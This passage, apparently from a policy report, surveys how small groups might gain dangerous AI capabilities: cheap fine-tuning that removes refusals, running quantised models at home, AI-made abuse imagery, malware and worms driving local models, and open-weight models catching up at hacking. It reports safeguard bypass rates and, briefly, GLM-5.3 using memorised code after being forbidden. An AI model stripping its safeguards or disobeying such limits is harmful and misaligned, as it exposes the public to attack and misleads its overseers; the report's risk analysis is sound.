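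Small groups benefit from this mainly indirectly. They lack the staff to run such a campaign, and a closed teacher model would refuse many of the questions they most want answered. But several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can download. A group can also distil from an open-weight model on its own hardware, where no provider can cut off its access.

Models copied through distillation may lack some of the original's abilities. British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading US models at hacking, although it beat the other open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the lag. This is a guess, but it is plausible if the teacher model's answers contained few examples of advanced attacks.

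### Training over the internet

If nobody will sell a group enough chips, it might try to train a large model over the internet, using computers contributed by thousands of people. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from big companies linking several of their own data centres, which is also called decentralised training but remains easy for governments to see.

Home internet connections are far too slow for normal training, in which the chips exchange updates to the weights, often several times a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

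Researchers get around the problem by letting each computer work alone for longer, perhaps a hundred or more training steps, before it sends the others a compressed summary of what has changed. Another approach splits the model so that each machine holds only part of it and cards with little memory can join. These methods waste some compute. Going from one group of machines to eight reduces performance as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute, and extending that trend to 10,000 machines suggests that the same result would take about six times as much compute.

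The public projects are small. INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, has ten billion weights and took about 6×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train. It performed about as well overall as a 1.5-billion-weight model from Alibaba, and its contributors supplied data-centre chips, not gaming computers. The largest public runs by the end of 2025 used about 6×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found, was then training a 72-billion-weight model at about a three-hundredth of the speed of a leading data centre.

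Prime Intellect also used more than 800 contributing machines to improve the reasoning of an existing model with 32 billion weights. This suits a scattered network better, because most machines only generate attempts at problems and a smaller number do the training.

These projects have grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the rates will last that long, because the projects would have to recruit ever more hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a hundred days, which would match GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation. However, Folding@home operated in public and was used for medical research.

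A covert group would have a much harder time. With the gaming card assumed in the previous section, training a model like DeepSeek-R1 in a hundred days would take about 6,000 cards if they worked together perfectly, and closer to 50,000 with the losses that Epoch AI describes. Criminals do hijack this many computers, but many of them have no powerful graphics card, and an owner may notice a computer running at full load for three months.

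Deceiving volunteers into lending their computers looks easier than hijacking machines. A group could announce a harmless project and fine-tune the finished model in private. But it would have spent months in public view building a model probably weaker than those already available to download. Pooled training matters more for governments that hope to limit what anyone trains. A large public network could keep producing open-weight models without any single data centre for them to regulate.

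### How dangerous can fine-tuning make an open model?

Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning is cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against models built to resist tampering. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers testing Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reported in April 2026 that an expert needed about ten hours and less than $500 of compute to cut the model's refusal rate on standard tests of harmful requests from 100 per cent to 5 per cent. The altered model gave detailed instructions for bombs and chemical weapons and kept nearly all its other abilities.

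The best evidence on adding abilities comes from OpenAI. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training tools to fine-tune one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

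They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a leading closed model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" risk, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Much of its improvement came from no longer refusing to answer and from using web search better, so fine-tuning added less new biological ability than one might infer from the rise in scores.

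Training made almost no difference to hacking ability. The small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and none of the models completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which specialised training did not fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety group agreed that fine-tuning had not brought the model to High, and OpenAI released it.

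OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published enough detail for readers to see where the study might be wrong. The team had better tools than almost any criminal, so the result looks like an upper limit. But its training data was fairly small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The team also didn't modify the rival open models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could achieve by modifying them.

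The result is also dated, because it concerned a model at about the level of o3, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could reach that level without any single release looking alarming. Few developers have run a similar test, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release. An attacker might not even need to fine-tune Kimi K3, since the government institutes found that it helped with hacking tasks without refusing.

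The hacking result suggests that a group with a million dollars might gain more by waiting for the next open-weight release than by fine-tuning the current one. Fine-tuning on expert data could change that. The difficulty of getting such data matters more than the price of chips, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle it would be.

### Which routes are realistic?

One competent person can now realistically download a strong open-weight model and remove its refusals. A group that includes an expert in the relevant field can realistically fine-tune a model for a narrow purpose, and AI agents are reducing the machine-learning knowledge this requires. A well-funded organisation could train a specialist biological model from scratch, but it would usually do better to adapt a published one.

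Training a general model from scratch becomes realistic for small groups only if costs keep falling. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of reaching a given ability will drop about a thousandfold in five years, which would bring the $5 million run down to $5,000. If the cost halves each year, which is closer to what experiments suggest for small-scale training, the run would still cost about $160,000 after five years, not counting failed attempts.

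By the time a small group can afford to train a dangerous model from scratch, models of the same ability will have been free to download for years. Training from scratch therefore adds to the danger mainly when an ability is so hazardous that every developer capable of building such a model withholds it. The group would then have to wait until it could afford to train one itself, or until somebody leaked one.

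## What can already be run on a home computer, and what harm has it done?

A downloaded model is useful at home only if the computer has enough memory to hold it. This limit is easy to calculate, and it is why some capable open-weight models run on a gaming PC while the largest usually need a rented server.

### Why memory is the main limit

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory and multiply with them, and the fetching usually takes longer than the multiplying. A graphics card therefore keeps the weights in its own fast memory. If they don't fit, the model runs much more slowly or not at all.

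The space the weights take up, in bytes, is roughly

$$M = \frac{P \times b}{8},$$

where *P* is the number of weights (also called parameters), *b* is the number of bits that store each one, and 8 is the number of bits in a byte. At 16 bits per weight, a common format for new models, 32 billion weights take 64 GB. At 4 bits they take 16 GB, which fits on a gaming card with 32 GB, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. A model with 700 billion weights takes about 350 GB at 4 bits, eleven times what the card can hold.

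Real files are somewhat larger. 8kSec suggests allowing 0.6 GB per billion weights at 4 bits, or about 19 GB for the smaller model, plus room for the text the model is processing. *Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) gives similar estimates for graphics cards. An 8 GB card holds a model with seven or eight billion weights, a 24 GB card holds one with 32 billion at 4 bits, and a 70-billion-weight model needs at least 48 GB.

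Memory speed also affects how fast a model runs. Nvidia's RTX PRO 5000, a workstation card, can read 1,344 GB a second. It could therefore read all 16 GB of the smaller model at most 84 times a second, which limits it to about 84 tokens a second for one user.

### Fitting a bigger model into less memory

Quantisation is a kind of rounding. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the weights lose precision. To limit this loss, most methods divide the weights into small groups and store a separate scale for each, which is one reason real files are larger than the formula predicts.

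Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits usually reduces quality only slightly, but going much further can reduce it a lot. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B whose weights can each take only three values. The 7.2 GB file fits on a 12 GB card, and used cards of that class sell for about $300. This version ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version but got 12 of 47 items right on a sorting task, while the 4-bit version got 19. This was one small test, and the entire drop in accuracy was in a single field of the answers.

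Another way to run a bigger model is to use only part of it at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion weights but uses only about three billion per token, so the processor reads far less. LLMCheck's *Local LLM Leaderboard for Mac* (2026) lists its published speed as 118 tokens a second on Apple's M5 Max chip.

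This design makes it more practical to keep most of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper than a graphics card's. The file is no smaller, because the next token may need any of the experts. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs ran a model with 748 billion weights on a PC with a single RTX 4090, a gaming card, and a large amount of main memory. Even at 4 bits each, the weights would take 374 GB, far more than a typical gaming PC's memory. Apple's computers share one pool of memory between the main and graphics processors, and LLMCheck's ranking has a category for machines with 512 GB. A wealthy hobbyist can therefore run some very large models at home, though probably not quickly.

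### How far home models trail the frontier

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on one gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki. The card, an RTX 5090, was then priced under $2,500. The comparison used four measures, including graduate-level science questions and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI concluded that anything the best models can do would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

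Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The experience of Alex Ellis, who runs a small software business, supports this. His *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026) rejects the claim that Qwen models with 27 or 35 billion weights come close to Anthropic's Opus. His graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but he couldn't trust the model to work unsupervised because it invented facts and got stuck in endless loops, most often when quantised to fit a consumer card. These faults matter less to a criminal who wants a thousand phishing emails than to one who wants a program that can break into a network by itself.

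Models small enough to run at home have improved since Epoch AI's comparison. On 14 August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The model can interpret images and video and handle about 262,000 tokens of text at once. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a 4-bit version runs on an RTX 3090, a gaming card first sold in 2020. In October, Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B led LLMCheck's ranking of 116 open models for Macs, just ahead of Recursive Flint and KAT-Coder-V2.5. By 5 December, exllamav3, a program for running models at home, supported models from the newer Qwen4 family, according to *exllamav3 v1.7.0リリース* (Local Model Watch, 2026).

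Many people who use these models have ordinary reasons to keep their data off other companies' servers. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) describes a software firm that runs Qwen and Google's Gemma 4 on a workstation with two graphics cards, partly because some of its clients forbid it to send their data to outside AI services.

If the lag measured in 2025 still held, the best model a gaming card could run in December 2026 would match the leading models from some time between December 2025 and June 2026. Ellis's experience suggests this projection overstates how well such a model would handle long, unsupervised tasks.

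Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by 5 to 22 months. These include the home-sized models, so the best home-sized model can't be ahead of the best open-weight model overall. Most of the largest models need a server, but renting one is affordable. Eight Nvidia H100 chips have 640 GB of memory in total, enough for the 700-billion-weight model at 4 bits, and would cost roughly $30 an hour to rent at the 2024 prices used earlier.

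Using a model that somebody else hosts is cheaper still, because many customers share the hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest available price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year from 2024 to 2025. An attacker willing to leave a payment record can therefore use a much stronger model than would fit on a gaming graphics card.

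### Which crimes would fit on a home computer?

Small models are also catching up with older, larger ones. In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND Corporation study, Puri (2026) collected results for more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and averaged each model's results on six tests into one score. Puri then looked at the models that had scored above 35 per cent by each date. The size that separated the smallest quarter of these models from the rest fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52 per cent.

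The paper appeared in January 2026, but Puri consulted its web sources in May 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The method also depends on which models people upload. If hundreds of people post variants of one good small model, the dividing line falls even if nobody has built a smaller model that is as good.

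Puri estimated how much computing an attacker would need to repeat four kinds of past campaign using models with fewer than 30 billion weights.

| Campaign | Past case | What the simulation had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Fraud against the network equipment maker Ubiquiti in 2015, which cost it over $46 million | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated Twitter accounts around the Brexit referendum | About 65,000 posts in two weeks |
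| Voice cloning | Telephone scams using a copied voice | A live conversation, with each reply ready in one or two seconds |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, an app released in 2019 | About 100,000 images |

To get the estimates, Puri measured how much calculation and memory traffic small text, image and speech models needed on a V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip. The simulation varied the number of messages, their length and the size of the model. Puri then widened the ranges tenfold in each direction to allow for overheads and efficiencies the simulation had missed. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip could handle much of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

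A rough calculation supports this for disinformation. A set of 65,000 posts, at about 75 tokens each, is about five million tokens. A Mac running Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B at 118 tokens a second could write them all in about twelve hours.

The simulation doesn't show that the campaigns would work. Puri accepts that models of this size may not yet be good enough, although experiments with people suggest that some are. In one experiment the study cites, open models with as few as seven billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces or voices from even smaller models only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

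The past cases come from 2015 to 2023, and companies and platforms may be better prepared now. The simulation also leaves out much of the attacker's work. In the phishing campaign, the attacker already controls company email accounts, and the disinformation campaign needs thousands of social media accounts that the platform doesn't delete. A home computer removes the cost of writing the messages, but that cost may never have been the main obstacle.

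Crime statistics can't show how much small models contribute to crime. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost in 2023 to business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate colleagues or suppliers. That total includes fraud committed without AI, and investigators rarely disclose which model a criminal used.

### Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults

The clearest harm from locally run models so far is the production of sexual images of children, and of adults who never consented. Image models are generally much smaller than leading language models, so home computers have been able to run them for years. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images of children and works to remove them, calls open models offenders' "tool of choice" in its report *Harm without limits* (2026). These models have no effective moderation, and offenders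 can train them further on abuse images.

Much of this training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of new weights without changing the originals and can run on an ordinary home computer. The resulting files are small, work offline and are easy to share. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 customised models, some of which offenders had trained to reproduce the likeness of known abuse victims. The new images continue the abuse of these victims, one of whom is now in her twenties, years after the physical abuse ended.

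Offenders also have a reason to avoid cloud services, which might keep records that identify them, and people worry that others will misuse AI on home computers for the same reason. On some forums, offenders warn each other against these services, and some forums ban members who use them.

In 2025 the charity identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Of the 2025 videos, 65 per cent fell into the most extreme legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the criminal videos made without AI. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is nearly three times the 2025 rate.

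These counts are a poor guide to how much material exists. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was 14 per cent higher than the previous year's. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before jumping in 2026. Part of that swing could reflect where analysts looked and what the public reported. The charity also can't see files on private computers or in encrypted messages, so it expects the true scale to be larger.

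The totals don't separate images made on home computers from those made with online services. Some offenders use "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and some chatbot sites have hosted abuse images. British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that the reports include images altered without AI.

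### What laws and removals have achieved

Britain already banned AI-generated sexual images of children and has now extended the law to the tools that make them. In February 2025 the government announced that it would criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for this purpose. By October 2026 the ban on adapting or sharing such models was in place, with up to five years in prison for developing one, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). Police who seize a computer can therefore bring charges over the model, even if its owner has deleted the images.

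When the Internet Watch Foundation published its report in March 2026, American federal law had no explicit offence covering the generators. Prosecutors can charge people who produce the images under child abuse laws if a real child appears, and under obscenity laws if the picture is wholly synthetic. However, a federal district court has indicated that the constitution may protect private possession of synthetic images. That would leave a gap, because someone can make and keep them on one computer. The European Union was still negotiating a law that would cover creating, fine-tuning and possessing such models.

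Laws protecting adults mostly target the images. In 2024, networks on Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 South Korean schools and universities, and from the military. Most victims were girls and young women, and more than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers. South Korea responded by making it a crime to possess or view sexually explicit deepfakes, and raised the sentence for creating and sharing them to seven years. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

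Removing a model from its original site can do little to stop people from using it, as the DeepNude app shows. The app turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, using a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in the first week. After the original code repository closed, copies appeared on other sites, and Puri reports that cloned versions are still in use.

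Closing a site probably deters some people who would have used the tool out of curiosity, and deleting an image from a platform spares the victim some further exposure. Neither step affects copies on private computers. The published counts show no overall decline, but it is too early to judge Britain's ban on generators from them. The bill was still before Parliament in March 2026, so the ban was in force for at most part of the period the latest figures cover.

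### Malware that runs its own model

Malware can also use a language model during an attack to examine a victim's computer and write new code to suit it. Most documented examples that rely on locally run models come from researchers.

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, a program that used a language model to carry out a ransomware attack. It turned out to be an academic prototype that its creators called *Ransomware 3.0*. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that the prototype contained written instructions for a model instead of ready-made attack code. The model searched the victim's files, wrote scripts to steal and encrypt them, and composed a ransom note suited to the victim. The paper *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that open models did this without any special trick to overcome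 their refusals.

ESET saw no sign that the PromptLock ransomware had been used against real victims, according to Notebookcheck. Its data-destruction feature was unfinished, and it asked for payment to a Bitcoin address linked to the currency's inventor, which a criminal would be unlikely to do. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* reports that the program relied on OpenAI's gpt-oss and needed more computing power than a standard PC has. An attacker could avoid that problem by running the model elsewhere and connecting to it over the internet.

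A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one that ran open-weight models on machines it had taken over and devised a separate attack for each new target. In fifteen seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

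*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the network was deliberately full of weaknesses and that the worm made no attempt to hide. Ordinary measures such as installing updates and dividing a network into separate sections would still obstruct it. But no AI company could shut off the model, and the attacker would pay nothing for each extra infection.

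Smaller models do much worse. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a small model on ordinary hardware controlled a program for remotely operating a hacked computer. The model completed 10.9 per cent of the tasks it attempted, mostly those that took a single step of reasoning, and it couldn't recover from its mistakes. If a break-in needed three such tasks in a row, and success at one didn't affect the next, only about one attempt in 770 would succeed. That success rate would be useless against one chosen target, but malware that reached 10,000 computers would succeed on about 13.

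Attackers may not need to install a model. Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, a small model that runs entirely on the user's computer. *Living off the Local Model* (Lucas, 2026) showed that an intruder who already had access to a computer could use Gemini Nano to find passwords and sort through private files. Security software that watches network traffic would not detect this use of the model, because its requests never leave the machine.

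Outside the laboratory, much of the AI-driven malware that security companies have found uses hosted models. CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco's Talos security team described in September 2026, uses DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini to choose its next step and can keep running if one of them becomes unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) adds that nobody has confirmed its use in a real attack. Hosted models are stronger than local ones, and the attacker doesn't have to move a model file of several gigabytes.

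Criminals can also hijack models that other people run on their own machines. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools* describes an attacker who did this to power automated hacking tools. It also cites research that found 175,000 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama, a popular program for local models, and could be reached from the internet. An attacker who uses one of these machines needs neither a graphics card nor an account with an AI company, and any records of the activity are on a stranger's computer.

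## What does the spread of hacking ability in 2026 show?

Hacking is the first dangerous AI ability that outsiders have been able to follow as it spread from a restricted model to models that anyone can download. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale because it was so good at breaking into software. Less than five months later, by the end of August, the Chinese company Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can do much of the same work. The leading models in this episode need servers, so their spread is better evidence about what criminals can rent than about what they can run at home.

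### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic's Mythos Preview could build exploits without human help. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the owner never allowed, such as reading private files or taking over the computer. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Chmura (2026) expected such models to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks, in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Anthropic at first let only selected defenders use Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

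Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on long tasks and cost roughly half as much to run. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. It scored highest among open-weight models in the government hacking tests mentioned earlier, but did not beat the American models.

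On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai also tried the model on 269 real software projects and reported 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and GLM-5.3 trailed Western models on other security and coding tests.

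Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back its weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected partners and verified users could use its most sensitive functions, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the two companies' most capable hacking models.

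The delay gave the partners a short head start. But the partners had to find the flaws, developers had to write fixes, and users had to install them, which often takes longer than two weeks. Z.ai's list of approved users also no longer limited access once the weights were public.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute, measured the lag in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. The institute looked for the closed model that each open-weight model most resembled and counted the months between their releases.

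AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. Eighteen of these suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually need a specialist with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best hacking models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

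AISI then tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even when new.

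AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It treats the result from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its results probably understate their ability slightly.

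The open-weight models were cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repeated runs help little if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion using different tests. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in hacking ability, and well below the strongest closed models. The table gives percentage scores on two of CAISI's tests. ExploitBench measures how much control a model can gain by exploiting 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The other test is a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles.

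| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI ran this comparison on versions of the closed models without their outer layer of safeguards. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, so the open-weight model's disadvantage is smaller in practice than in the scores. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating a criminal purpose.

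Neither institute could say in July how quickly open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability after that, in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that the short lag between closed and open-weight models before those jumps did not show that open-weight models would repeat them.

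### Did GLM-5.3 catch up with Mythos Preview?

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. In its tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. The paper also cites a CAISI assessment from 17 September, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

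Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments think open-weight models are unsafe. But other testers got similar results when they tested the safeguards. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another, and the model refused none of them. The exact bypass rate matters little, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

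*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's thirteen scenarios at least once. It moved between machines, wrote and repaired its own tools, and extracted the target data. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Completing a scenario at least once doesn't show that the model would succeed most of the time. An attacker with only one chance at a target needs that reliability, but one with thousands of possible targets doesn't.

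Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Doubling GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench would give about 43 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.5's score and well below Mythos Preview's. This is only a rough estimate, because the Japanese result may not apply to CAISI's version of the test.

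GLM-5.3 looks further behind in hacking as a whole. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that it is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, but only matches the closed models that led six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Most likely, Z.ai nearly caught up in the skill it trained for but remained further behind in other hacking skills.

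High scores on tests built from public code, which may include CyberGym, can overstate how well any model would find a flaw that nobody has seen before, because the model may have memorised the original code during training. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on a memorised copy of the code, which makes a planted change easier to spot. The model repeatedly did this even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also rely on memorised code.

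One way around the problem is to test models on unpublished flaws. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a benchmark of ten such flaws, which its creators found in their own security work. One of them would have let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, beat Opus 4.6 on the benchmark. The sample is small and comes from one team, but the result suggests that the lag for some common kinds of attack may be shorter than the government institutes measured.

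### Turning published fixes into attacks

When a software developer fixes a flaw, the fix often becomes public before it reaches users. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. During it, an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong, then attack people who still have the old version. In the past, few attackers could do this because turning a fix into an exploit took a lot of time and expertise.

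*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could write such exploits for Firefox using only what was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The model built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer without a click or download. An attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords and log in to some services as the victim. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing to develop, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened, though the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

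A first-time attacker would probably pay more than $1,000. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. The attacks on the most recent versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw, so the six successes aren't six independent proofs that a published fix is enough. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that second flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

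The Epoch AI team's 6 out of 6 and Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18 measure different things. Anthropic counted how many individual fixes its model could turn into an exploit, whereas the Epoch AI team needed only one usable fix in each release. Mythos Preview's exploits also ran the attacker's own code, which is harder than reading a file.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, though the team spent about another $100,000 on them. So a well-defended program could still withstand attacks by an open-weight model in October 2026. The researchers didn't expect this to last. They pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which early tests suggested might be better at such attacks. Moonshot planned to release its weights in early November.

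### What a home computer can do

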